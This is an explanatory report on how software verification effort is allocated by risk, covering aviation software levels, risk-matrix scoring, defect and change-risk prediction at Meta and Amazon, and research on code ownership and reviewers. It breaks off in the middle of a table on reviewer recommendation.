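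Regulators express tolerable risk as a rate, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But DO-178C's objectives concern correctness, and a higher software level has more of them. Rushby calls this mismatch a conundrum and a significant topic that has received little attention. Testing cannot directly show that software meets such a rate, because a single computer would have to run for more than 100,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

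Rushby favours an answer that other researchers proposed over a decade earlier. In this account, software is perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Checking cannot guarantee perfection, but more checking can make perfection more likely. The chance of failure in any hour is the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails in that hour.

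Suppose engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a program contains a dangerous fault, and that such a fault would cause a failure about once in 100,000 hours. The overall failure rate is then one per 10 million hours. If further checking reduces the chance of a fault to 1 in 1,000, the rate falls to one per 100 million hours. This reasoning explains the levels, but it depends on how much each level reduces the chance of a dangerous fault, and nobody has published good figures for that.

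Perfection in this sense also covers the requirements. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point to some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty code. DO-178C leaves safety analysis to other standards and concentrates on whether the software meets its requirements. Much of the extra work at Level A, including MC/DC, may therefore go into preventing coding errors, the less common cause of failure. But that work may be why coding errors are rare in service, so their rarity is a weak argument for dropping it.

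### Do higher levels have fewer defects?

The most direct evidence comes from German's CrossTalk article, which describes static analysis of military aircraft software, done both with automated tools and by people reading the code. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, fuel and brakes. German reports no significant difference between the anomaly rates of Level A and Level B code, and surprising amounts of code at both levels that could never run.

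The programming language seemed to matter much more. The worst program in C had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, compared with an average of four in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language that makes code easier to analyse. Only about 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications. Code walkthroughs by independent reviewers found about 60% of the anomalies, more than any other technique.

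Daniels (2019) disputes the conclusion about levels in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers. Daniels had led one of the teams that did the analysis, on the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, in about 1996, and writes that time pressure led the teams to examine most of the code before it went through DO-178B's verification process. The anomalies also ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst C program, which Daniels personally analysed, came from a supplier that had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write it. An FAA-approved engineer later rejected the program. In a second message, Daniels allowed that some of the code might have been fully verified, but not the majority.

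If Daniels is right, the comparison shows very little about the levels, because most of the code had not yet had the checking that distinguishes them. Daniels is recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, works in the verification business, and had quoted German's finding without objection in the 2014 paper. But the account is specific and comes from someone who did the work, while German's article gives no separate figures for the two levels.

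Even a sound comparison of Levels A and B would be a poor test of the whole system of levels. Under DO-178B, the edition in force at the time, Level A had 66 objectives and Level B had 65, by Rushby's count. The extra objective was MC/DC, and the other differences were mainly in independence. Anomaly rates varied a hundredfold between programs, so a small benefit from Level A would have been very hard to detect. Comparing Level A with Level D would be more revealing, but Daniels says the teams looked only at Levels A and B because analysing everything on the aircraft would have cost too much.

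Dodd and Habli (2012), in *Safety certification of airborne software*, used data from 58 software releases in nine aerospace projects to predict whether software would pass its safety audits. Such predictions are useful to a company preparing for certification, but an audit checks compliance with the standard, and compliant software can still contain dangerous faults. Dodd and Habli had unusually good access to industrial data. They also describe problems with the confidentiality of such data, which helps to explain why there is so little research of this kind.

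Defenders of the standards rely mainly on aviation's safety record. In 2014, Daniels wrote that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to software failure. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened after he wrote, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had not classified that aircraft's flight-control software as potentially catastrophic. Rushby, who also thinks DO-178B is effective, adds that software has prevented many accidents. Pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground used to cause half of all aviation deaths, and warning systems that depend on software have largely eliminated such crashes.

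Graydon and Holloway find the argument from the record unconvincing. Companies that follow the standards may simply be careful, and several participants at a workshop the two organised in 2014 thought the best teams would build safe software without any standard. Rushby partly agrees, and gives some of the credit to the industry's experience, safety culture and habit of investigating every accident. The record is also an average over software of every level, so it offers almost no evidence about whether the differences between levels are worth their cost.

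McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, proposes checking whether each higher level in a safety standard reduces uncertainty more than the level below it. Experts could do this first on paper, then with student projects, and finally with company data. McDermid suspects that some standards would fail this check, and names the European railway standard EN 50128 as an example.

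Daniels proposes having one team verify an open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C and then continue to Levels B and A, recording the defects found and the effort spent at each stage. This would measure the rate of return that the search-theory rule requires, for checks that companies have paid for since 1992. One program would not be enough, since a mature library may have few defects left to find, but a few such trials would provide better evidence about the levels than anything in the C-130J dispute.

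## How is the risk of each part of a system estimated?

A ranking by risk, unlike a DO-178C level, requires an estimate of how likely each part of the code is to fail. A company can ask people who know the system, or it can use records of past failures to predict where new ones will occur. Harm is usually easier to judge because a company knows, for example, roughly how much money its payment system brings in. Most of the research is therefore about likelihood.

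### Scoring by judgement

Companies of all sizes use risk-based testing, a procedure that turns people's judgements into a test plan. *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches* (Felderer, Großmann and Schieferdecker, 2018) describes a version with seven steps. A team lists the items it could test, such as components or features. It estimates how likely each item is to be faulty, estimates the impact of a failure, and multiplies the two. It then groups the items into risk levels such as high, medium and low, decides how thoroughly to test each level, and adapts that plan to each component. Test results can change the ratings. If a component rated low turns out to have many faults, the team should raise its rating and test it more.

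Felderer and colleagues count reviews as a form of testing, so reviewers can also use the same risk levels to decide how closely to read the code. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) lists several reasons to expect more failures in a product: it is complex, uses new technology, or has changed a lot, testers found many defects in it earlier, or its developers are inexperienced.

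Suppose the online shop has a fourth component that calculates delivery charges. The team scores the likelihood of a serious failure in the next year from 1 to 5: under 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 30%, 30% to 70%, and over 70%. It scores impact from 1 to 5 by the cost of the failure: under $1,000, up to $10,000, up to $100,000, up to $1 million, and over $1 million.

| Component | Chance of failure | Likelihood score | Cost of failure | Impact score | Scores multiplied | Expected loss |
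|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product search | 40% | 4 | $50,000 | 3 | 12 | $20,000 |
| Payment code | 5% | 2 | $2 million | 5 | 10 | $100,000 |
| Delivery charges | 20% | 3 | $30,000 | 3 | 9 | $6,000 |
| Sales report | 40% | 4 | $5,000 | 2 | 8 | $2,000 |

A real team would normally choose the scores directly, without writing down the percentages and dollars behind them. It might then decide to test everything above 11 thoroughly and everything from 6 to 11 moderately. The product search would get thorough testing, but the payment code would get only as much testing as the sales report, even though the payment code's expected loss is 50 times as large.

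### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that these scores are ordinal, so they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A failure of the payment code costs 40 times as much as a failure of the product search, but its impact score is 5 compared with 3. The payment failure is also an eighth as likely, and its likelihood score is half as large. Multiplying the scores therefore gives the 40-fold difference in cost less weight than the eightfold difference in likelihood, which wrongly ranks the payment code below the product search.

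Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the standard rates the harm of each spill separately, so the leak that loses less fuel gets the higher risk rating.

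Vague boundaries between scores cause trouble too. ISO 26262 lets carmakers rate exposure by how often a dangerous situation arises instead of by its share of driving time. Its guidance puts a situation in E2 if most drivers meet it a few times a year, and in E3 if an average driver meets it once a month or more. An engineer could argue for either score if drivers meet the situation eight times a year. Krisper points out that a one-step difference can lower a grade from D to C and halve the cost of development, so a carmaker has a good reason to prefer the lower score.

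Adding scores works better than multiplying them if every step on both scales represents the same multiple, because the scores then work like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Suppose the shop rescores likelihood so that 1 means under 1%, 2 means 1% to 10%, and 3 means more than 10%. Each step on either scale is now a roughly tenfold increase. The totals are 7 for the payment code, 6 for both the product search and the delivery charges, and 5 for the sales report. The payment code comes first again, although the product search and the delivery charges now tie. ISO 26262 adds its ratings, which is why its grades reflect risk better than the shop's multiplied scores.

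Krisper would prefer to replace scores with ranges that experts estimate for each quantity, such as a 2% to 10% chance of failure and a cost of $1 million to $4 million. A computer would then draw thousands of random values from those ranges and calculate how often the loss exceeded any given amount. Krisper's research group is developing a tool of this kind. The ranges would still be guesses, but a company can check a guess of a 5% chance of failure per year against what happens across many components, which it can't do with a score of 2.

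Felderer and colleagues suggest the easier precaution of considering likelihood and impact separately when setting levels. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can both score 10, but they call for different checks. The shop might want a specialist to read any code that could cause the disaster, while simple automated tests may be enough to prevent the nuisance.

### Do people agree about likelihood?

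In *Experiences from an Initial Study on Risk Probability Estimation* (Ramler and Felderer, 2013), six people on an industrial software project rated how likely each of the system's components was to be faulty. The researchers later compared these ratings with the defects in the released version. The six people agreed moderately with one another, and their ratings corresponded significantly with the actual defects.

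The later paper *A Lightweight Approach for Estimating Probability in Risk-Based Software Testing* (Ramler, Felderer and Leitner, 2017) cites the same study as a reason for caution, since experts seem to underestimate likelihood and can contradict each other. The paper also notes that small and medium-sized companies mostly rely on expert opinion, if they estimate risk at all.

Both accounts can be right, because experts who underestimate every likelihood by half still rank the components correctly. In the search-theory formula, halving every expected loss also halves λ, so the company would divide a fixed number of review hours the same way. It would misjudge only whether more hours were worth buying. Uneven errors are more harmful. For example, if developers are too confident about code they wrote themselves, that code will get too little review.

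Some disagreement probably arises because likelihood is defined in different ways. Felderer and Schieferdecker define it as the chance that a failure occurs, but the seven-step procedure uses the chance that a component contains a fault. A badly written export feature that only three customers use could have a high chance of containing a fault but a low chance of failing. A team can avoid this confusion by asking separately how likely the code is to be wrong and how often anyone runs it.

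### Using the record of past defects

Prediction from data works because defects are concentrated in a small part of most systems. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 1% of a project's files were involved in more than 60% of customer-reported defects. In switching software, 3% of the code accounted for over 90% of the faults that affected customers. *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) found a strong concentration in a telecommunications system. *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems* (Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell, 2005) showed that a statistical model could predict which files would contain most of the faults.

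Ramler and colleagues tested a much simpler prediction, that a file with many defects in one version will have many in the next. They used data from jEdit, a text editor for programmers. In each of four versions, a tenth of the files contained between 71% and 90% of the defects. The researchers ranked the files of version 4.0 by how many defects each had in the previous version. The top 20% contained about 75% of the defects in version 4.0, and the top half contained more than 90%.

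They also used the old counts to predict whether a file would have many defects (four or more), a few (one to three), or none. These predictions were right for 73% to 78% of files. In version 4.0, the method was right for 73% of files, but predicting no defects for every file would have been right for 77%, because 203 of the 265 files they could compare had none.

The method was still far more useful than that trivial prediction, because it found nearly all the worst files. Of the eleven files with four or more defects, it put ten in the top class and one in the middle class. It put 33 files in the top class altogether, so a tester who followed it would also have checked 23 files that had fewer defects than predicted, which is a reasonable amount of extra work to find the other ten.

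A ranking based on old defects gives no estimate of a new file's risk. In version 4.0, 41 of the 306 files were outside the comparison, and Ramler and colleagues recommend that people judge such cases. The method also assumes that the development process changes little between versions. A team that has just handed most of its programming to AI agents should probably give its old defect counts less weight.

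The best comparison of experts with data comes from Meta, which restricts changes during busy periods such as holidays. Managers used to ask an expert in each area of the code to list the folders where a change seemed most likely to cause an incident. Mockus and colleagues applied those lists to past changes. The lists would have flagged 27.3% of the changes and caught 38.5% of the incidents. Flagging as many changes at random would have caught about 27.3% of the incidents, so the experts did only moderately better than chance.

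Mockus and colleagues then built a statistical model that scored every file using five facts about it. The most important were whether a change to the file had caused an incident before, whether the file belonged to a team that provides critical services, and the file's length. When it flagged the same share of changes, the model caught 56% of the incidents.

The experts had a harder task in some ways. Nobody had time to rate individual files, so they listed whole folders, and a risky folder contains plenty of harmless files. The comparison therefore shows that a model is better than a list of folders, but it doesn't show how well an expert would judge individual changes. A company with thousands of changes a day can't ask an expert about each one, though, so the list of folders is the realistic alternative to a model.

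Defect records can also mislead, because they partly reflect where people looked. Fenton and Ohlsson found that the modules with the most faults before release tended to have few afterwards. One explanation is that testers had already found and removed the faults. A team that ranks files by the bugs its testers reported may therefore send reviewers to code that is now in fairly good condition. Counting only the faults that reached users should help, although the team will have fewer faults to learn from.

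### Scoring each change

Reviewers read changes, so scoring a change is often more useful than scoring a file. Adding a comment to the most dangerous file in the system is harmless, as Mockus and colleagues point out, while a large edit to several ordinary files might not be. Researchers call scoring changes just-in-time defect prediction because the score is ready when the developer submits the change.

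The best-known study is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei and colleagues, 2013). *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that inspecting a small portion of changes could prevent a substantial fraction of the faulty ones. The size and complexity of a change were the strongest predictors, and the developer's experience added some information.

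Kamei and colleagues also measured how many faulty changes a reviewer would find for a given amount of reading, usually counted in lines of code. Accounting for the amount of reading can reverse a ranking based only on how likely each change is to be faulty. Suppose a team has time to read 2,000 lines. It could read one 2,000-line change with a 40% chance of being faulty, or twenty 100-line changes with a 5% chance each. On average, the team would find 0.4 faulty changes by reading the large change and 1 by reading the small ones.

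In *Effort-Aware Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, Yang and colleagues (2016) used this measure and found that some very simple rankings, which need no training on past defects, could do better than trained models. One such ranking puts the smallest changes first. A company could set that up in an afternoon, so anyone selling a complicated model should have to show that it does better.

The result depends on the measure, however. Counting faulty changes gives a misspelled label the same weight as an error that charges customers twice. Counting lines leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand each new piece of code, which may be needed twenty times for twenty small changes. Large changes may also contain several faults each. A team that reviewed small changes first would leave its largest changes until last, which few engineers would consider safe. Under the rule of equal returns, the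 team would instead rank changes by the loss that an hour of review prevents, but most prediction research estimates only the chance of a fault.

It is also hard to know which past changes were faulty. Most studies start from a change that fixed a bug and use a rule of thumb to guess which earlier change introduced it. Mockus and colleagues warn that these guesses can be extremely inaccurate and the errors have an enormous effect on the predictions. Meta investigates every serious incident and records the change that triggered it. Such records take a lot of work to produce, but a company that already investigates its incidents can collect them with little extra work.

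Kurup and colleagues had similar records at Amazon Prime Video, which blocks all changes during major live sports events because a failure would affect millions of viewers. They used 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused an incident. To avoid using information about individual developers, they described each change by 28 features of the code and the edit, such as the number of functions, how deeply conditions were nested, and violations of style rules. Their best statistical model caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct. That works out to roughly 117 risky changes caught and nine false alarms.

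They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from 2025, to pick out the risky changes after showing it six labelled examples. It caught almost as many, 78%, but only 16% of its warnings were correct, which implies more than 600 false alarms. Its answers still contained a lot of information, because it caught that 78% by flagging only about a quarter of all the changes. Newer models may well do better.

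The 93% is probably too optimistic for everyday use. Kurup and colleagues trained the model on nine tenths of the changes and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every change. Unless they split the changes in chronological order, this method lets the model learn from later changes when it predicts earlier ones, which is impossible in practice. The data also included only 149 risky changes. On a larger public collection of changes to open-source projects, the same kind of model caught a larger share of the faulty ones (88%), but only 69% of its warnings were correct.

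The most useful predictors of risk differed between studies. At Prime Video, removing measures of how much code a change added or deleted left the model's performance almost unchanged, while the complexity of the code was much more useful. At Meta, the best predictors were an earlier incident in the same files and a connection to critical services. Since the best predictors seem to vary between companies, each company should test predictors on its own history before relying on them.

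A factor can also predict failures well without causing them. In the Meta data, changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents, as were changes to files with more thorough tests. Mockus and colleagues think experienced engineers recognise dangerous code and check it more, but can't catch everything. Someone who took the model as advice might remove reviewers to lower a change's risk score. When several predictors worked about equally well, Meta's engineers avoided this problem by using the ones that encouraged developers to take sensible precautions.

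Even an accurate prediction may not change what developers do. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis et al., 2013) describes a field trial at Google in which developers saw warnings on files that an algorithm had flagged as likely to contain bugs. The trial found no identifiable change in the developers' behaviour. This is unsurprising, because a warning that a file often has bugs gives the developer nothing specific to fix. Meta's review tool now gives reasons for a high score, highlights suspicious lines and suggests ways to reduce the risk.

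### Why vulnerabilities are harder to predict

Vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit, are much rarer than ordinary defects, so false alarms are a bigger problem when predicting them. Suppose a system has 10,000 files, and a predictor catches 80% of the bad ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. If 2,000 files have ordinary defects, the predictor flags 1,600 of them and 400 others, so 80% of its warnings are correct. If only 20 files have vulnerabilities, the same predictor flags 16 of them and 499 others, so a reviewer would have to read about 32 flagged files to find each vulnerable one.

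There are also fewer known vulnerabilities to learn from. Customers complain when a delivery charge is wrong, but a vulnerability can sit unnoticed in the code for years, and the file will look sound in the records until somebody finds the flaw. The chance of an attack also depends on more than the code, because an attacker who discovers a weakness will use it deliberately and repeatedly. A fault that would almost never cause harm by accident can therefore become almost certain to cause it.

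Felderer and colleagues describe a method that relies less on historical counts. It comes from RASEN, a research project on security testing. The team begins with possible attacks and the damage each could do. It then uses scanning tools and simulated attacks to find weaknesses, and revises its estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed. In the shop, the team might first guess that an attacker has a small chance of reading other customers' orders. If a tester manages to do so in an afternoon, the team should raise its estimate sharply.

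This method works well for threats that the team has thought of. When the team can't estimate likelihood well, it is probably safer to rely on criticality, as the safety standards do. The shop can require careful review of any code that handles passwords, payments or data from strangers, even if that code has never caused a problem.

### How Meta's Diff Risk Score works

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta uses the score in about twenty tools, including some that find extra reviewers for risky changes and others that automatically approve some safe ones. Abreu, Murali and colleagues explain how they built it in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024).

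The earlier version was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that adds up weighted facts about a change and converts the total into a probability. It used about a dozen facts, such as the number of files changed, earlier incidents in those files, and the author's experience. It could not analyze the code itself, so a change that only added comments could get a high score because of the file it was in, and a well-known dangerous mistake might get a low score if it was in a file with few earlier incidents.

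Abreu and colleagues therefore turned to a language model, in three steps.

1. They started with CodeLlama, a model that Meta had already trained on code and ordinary text, and trained it further on Meta's own past changes. The new material included the title of each change and the author's plan for testing it, as well as the edited lines. The resulting model, iDiffLlama, had 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.
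2. They fine-tuned this model, meaning that they trained it for one particular task. They had 855,282 past changes, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. Because so few were harmful, they resampled the examples until there were five harmless changes for each harmful one. Each example ended with a label, 1 if the change had caused an incident and 0 if it had not, and the model learned to produce that label.
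3. To score a new change, they give the model the same kind of text without the label. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Meta reads off the probability that the next piece is a 1 and uses it as the score.

Reading the model's probability is better than asking it to write a score, because the score has to rank thousands of changes and Abreu and colleagues expected written scores to be inconsistent from one change to the next.

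However, the score overstates the true chance of an incident, because one in six training examples was harmful, compared with about one in 430 real changes. If the model is otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of only about 1.2%. This doesn't matter as long as Meta uses the score to rank changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as high-risk if its score is above the 95th percentile.

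Abreu and colleagues tested the model on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, all later than the training examples. These included 305 incidents.

| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the fine-tuned model | Incidents the fine-tuned model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 57.7% |
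| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 11.5% |

The fine-tuned model is clearly better at finding the most dangerous changes. The two methods look similar in the bottom row, but the number of incidents left among the safer half of changes falls from about 47 to about 35, which matters to a company that wants to stop reviewing that half.

Training on Meta's own incidents accounted for most of the improvement. Before fine-tuning iDiffLlama, Abreu and colleagues used it only to summarise each change as a list of numbers, from which a separate classifier predicted incidents. This caught 22.6% of incidents in the 10% of changes rated riskiest, fewer than the old regression. The fine-tuned model also beat a model more than twice its size that was trained on Meta's code but not on Meta's past changes. In a part of Meta whose changes were not in its training data, the fine-tuned model worked nearly as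 well, catching 39.4% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes.

In their 2026 account of Meta's automatic approvals, Adams and colleagues give a stronger example, in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. This illustrates what Meta optimises the score for, but they report no test with that result. Meta may have improved the model since 2023, but only the 42.3% figure has published evidence.

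Suppose developers submit 100,000 changes, 200 of which would cause incidents, and a risk score flags 10,000 changes, including 120 (60%) of the harmful ones. Harmful changes then make up 1.2% of the flagged group and about 0.09% of the rest, so they are about 13.5 times as common in the flagged group. If the score flags 42.3% of the harmful changes, which is the measured figure, they are about 6.6 times as common.

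An hour spent reviewing the flagged changes will therefore usually prevent far more harm than an hour spent on the rest, if both take equally long to read and reviewers are equally good at finding faults in them. But 40% of the harmful changes, or 57.7% on the measured figure, are outside the flagged group, so a company that reviewed only flagged changes would never look at them. Most flagged changes are also harmless. Even in Adams's example, 98.8% of them would cause no incident, so a high score justifies a careful reading but is a poor reason to reject a change.

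Reviewing the flagged changes may take more than 10% of the review time even if only 10% of changes are flagged, since large changes tend to get higher scores. The score also doesn't fully reflect how much harm a change could do. Meta records an incident only when a problem is serious, for instance when a main function stops working or users' privacy is at stake. Among recorded incidents, a brief outage gets the same training label as a disastrous one. To allocate review time according to expected loss, a company would have to combine the score with a separate estimate of the damage.

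Meta acknowledged in August 2025 that the score gives an imperfect, statistical understanding of risk. The training data is also limited, because Meta's engineers normally reviewed each other's changes before merging them and may have corrected dangerous mistakes. The model therefore learned which changes cause incidents despite review. Some changes may get low scores because reviewers are good at catching their mistakes, and those changes would become more dangerous if reviewers stopped reading them.

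## Does it matter who owns the code and who reviews it?

Reviewers can correct a dangerous mistake only if they recognise it, which is easier when they know the code. A company can therefore choose who reviews a change as well as how much time they spend on it, and send the riskiest changes to the people who know the files best. Most research on this measures code ownership, meaning each developer's share of the work on a piece of code. The owner in this sense is the developer who has made the most changes, who may have no formal duty to approve other people's changes.

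Developers have long disagreed about whether code should have a clear owner. Eric Raymond, a writer on open-source software, argued for sharing it because "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The opposing theory is that too many contributors make code worse. The best-known study on that side is *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues. In its introduction, which Bacchelli reproduces in *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, they suspect that code with many occasional contributors and nobody clearly in charge suffers from misunderstandings and conflicting goals. They also acknowledge that putting one person in charge of each component creates bottlenecks.

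### Measuring ownership

Bird and colleagues' two main measures were the top contributor's share of the changes and the number of minor contributors, each of whom made less than 5% of the changes. Suppose six people have made 50 changes to the online shop's file of delivery charges.

| Developer | Changes | Share | Type of contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 60% | Major |
| Ben | 12 | 24% | Major |
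| Chloe | 5 | 10% | Major |
| Dan | 1 | 2% | Minor |
| Eve | 1 | 2% | Minor |
| Finn | 1 | 2% | Minor |

The top share is 60%, and there are three minor contributors. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but Bird and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 2% to 10%.

Counting lines can give a very different answer. If Dan's single change rewrote 400 of the file's 500 lines, Dan is a minor contributor by number of changes but wrote 80% of the current file. Researchers have used both kinds of measure, but Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024) point out in *Code Ownership* that little was known about how they differ.

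### The evidence from Microsoft

Bird and colleagues studied the binaries, or compiled files, that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. Binaries with more minor contributors had more faults before release and more failures afterwards. The ownership measures correlated with faults before release more strongly than size and complexity did, and adding them to a statistical model improved its predictions.

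In a further test, Bird and colleagues deleted the minor contributors' work from their data, and a method that predicts defects from patterns of contribution became much worse. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, describe this as showing that removing such contributions can improve software. That goes too far. Bird and colleagues removed the contributions only from a data set, so the test shows that minor contributions help to locate defects, but not that Windows would have had fewer defects without them.

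Greiler and colleagues wanted results that a team could act on. A binary may contain hundreds of files, each with a different owner, so knowing that it lacks an owner is of little use. They examined individual files and directories in six releases of four Microsoft products: Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Most files had only one or two contributors per release, so they counted anyone who made less than half of a file's changes as a minor contributor. By that definition, everyone except Ana would be a minor contributor to the shop's file.

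Files with more minor contributors again had more bugs. Weakly owned files, in which nobody made more than half the changes, had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. 90% of directories had no weakly owned files, so a team with little review time can find nearly all its weakly owned code in a small part of the system.

Greiler and colleagues built a statistical model that used only ownership measures. Of the files it flagged as having had a bug, 74% had one, but it found only 38% of all such files. For directories, the figures were 76% and 60%. Reviewing only weakly owned code would therefore miss many defects. A second model used only the number of edits, and just 19% of its warnings were correct. This suggests that ownership measures capture more than how often a file is edited, although it is surprising that the edits-only model scored exactly 19% in all twelve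 tests across six releases.

### Weaker results in open-source projects

Foucault, Falleri and Blanc repeated the study in 2014 on seven Java projects (*Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*). Under their most favourable settings, fewer than half of the projects showed a substantial correlation between ownership and faults. Much of the relationship seemed to reflect size, because large modules have more developers and more faults. In JDT Core, part of a popular programming tool, the correlation between minor contributors and faults fell from 0.77 to 0.47 once they allowed for size. In Log4J, which programs use to record events, it fell from 0.59 to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant.

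The researchers came to doubt the accuracy of the public data sets they had used for their fault counts. For their next study, *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (2015), Foucault, Teyton and colleagues identified bug fixes by hand in seven other projects, including Jenkins, jQuery and Rails. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

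| Study | Unit | Correlation of bugs with top contributor's share | Correlation of bugs with minor contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greiler and colleagues | Files | −0.25 to −0.48 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Greiler and colleagues | Directories | −0.42 to −0.65 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Foucault and colleagues, 2014 | Java packages, since the last release | −0.52 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Foucault and colleagues, 2015 | Modules | −0.02 to −0.62 | 0.56 to 0.80 |

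In Foucault and colleagues' 2015 study, the number of minor contributors correlated with bugs at least as strongly as it did at Microsoft. The correlation with the top contributor's share varied more and was close to zero in one project. But even the number of minor contributors added almost no information beyond the total number of developers, since the correlation between the two was 0.90 or more in every project. In all seven projects, the best predictor of bugs was the number of lines, modifications or developers. A team that wants to find risky open-source code can count the people who have edited it.

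Open-source projects also differ from Windows in who contributes. In the 2015 sample, between 50% and 79% of developers were minor contributors to everything they touched, while most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one component. A minor contributor to a Windows binary was therefore usually an expert on another part of Windows. This could explain the different results, but when Foucault and colleagues counted minor contributors who were major contributors elsewhere separately from those who were not, their predictions did not improve.

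### Does weak ownership cause defects?

Difficult code could produce the same pattern even if ownership had no effect. Suppose every new feature in the shop requires an edit to one badly designed file. Many people will edit that file, and its design will cause many bugs. Making Ana its only editor wouldn't fix the design, and everyone else would have to wait for Ana.

Bugs could also weaken ownership, if engineers from several teams come in to repair a faulty file. Greiler and colleagues checked for this by leaving bug fixes out of their ownership counts, which made little difference. But they found other causes of weak ownership when they interviewed Microsoft engineers, including badly structured code, another team reorganising the code, and files being handed from one team to another. Any of these might also cause bugs.

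The interviews also showed that weak ownership is sometimes deliberate. Office discouraged strong ownership and had its engineers work on many files, but an expert in the area had to approve their changes. Engineers worried about files that several groups had been changing without anyone realising it, but not about files they knew many people edited.

Greiler and colleagues therefore advise against imposing strong ownership everywhere, and suggest reviewing changes to weakly owned files carefully. The review advice is sound even if ownership has no effect on quality, because weak ownership can still help identify risky files. Reorganising teams around ownership is a bigger step and needs better evidence. A company could get some by assigning owners to a randomly chosen half of its weakly owned directories and comparing defects between the two halves a year later.

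### Reviewers know the code too

Counting only authors also overlooks people who know a file from reviewing it. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) measured this knowledge in two releases of Qt, an application toolkit, and four of OpenStack, a cloud platform.

The method gives each change one unit of credit and divides it equally among the reviewers. Suppose Dan reviewed 20 of the 50 changes to the delivery file, ten alone and ten with one colleague. Dan gets ten units for the changes reviewed alone and five for the shared ones, which is 30% of the total. That makes Dan a major reviewer, though a minor author. Eve, who also wrote one change and reviewed one other alone, is minor in both roles.

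Thongtanunam and colleagues found that 67% to 86% of the people who contributed to a module had written none of its changes, yet they took part in reviewing 21% to 39% of those changes. Of the developers usually classed as minor contributors because they wrote few changes, 13% to 58% were major contributors once the researchers counted reviews. Modules were more likely to have defects after release if a larger share of their developers were minor contributors in both writing and reviewing, even after the researchers allowed for a module's size and how much it had changed.

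Thongtanunam (2016) concludes that a module with many minor authors should not count as risky if those authors have reviewed many of its changes. This conclusion is a little too strong for a correlation, since the module may be risky for other reasons. But a company that ranks files by ownership should include its review records, or it will misjudge experienced reviewers like Dan.

Other studies have examined the reviews themselves, adding review coverage, participation and reviewer expertise to statistical models of defects after release. Coverage is the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation is how actively the reviewers took part. A change that a colleague approves after ten seconds without a comment counts fully towards coverage but shows almost no participation. Thongtanunam and colleagues cite evidence linking review activity to post-release defects, and they excluded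 any module with unreviewed changes so that gaps in coverage would not distort their results. Their findings about who reviewed the code therefore come only from modules in which every change was reviewed.

### Experts have limited time

If reviewers who know the code find more, every author will want one. Suppose an expert reviews twice as fast as a newcomer, removing 39% of the remaining loss each hour while the newcomer removes 22%. In two hours on the shop's payment code, which has an expected loss of $100,000, the expert saves about $24,000 more than the newcomer. On the sales report, which has an expected loss of $2,000, the difference is less than $500. The shop should reserve its experts for the payment code and let newcomers learn on the sales report.

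In *Exploring the Notion of Risk in Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2022), Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh took past changes from three large projects (Roslyn, Rust and Kubernetes) and simulated replacing one reviewer of each change with the person an automatic method would have chosen. They then calculated how many of the changed files the reviewers knew, how much work fell on the ten busiest reviewers, and how many files were known to at most one active developer.

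| Who gets the change | Reviewers' knowledge of the files | Work for the ten busiest | Files that at most one person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
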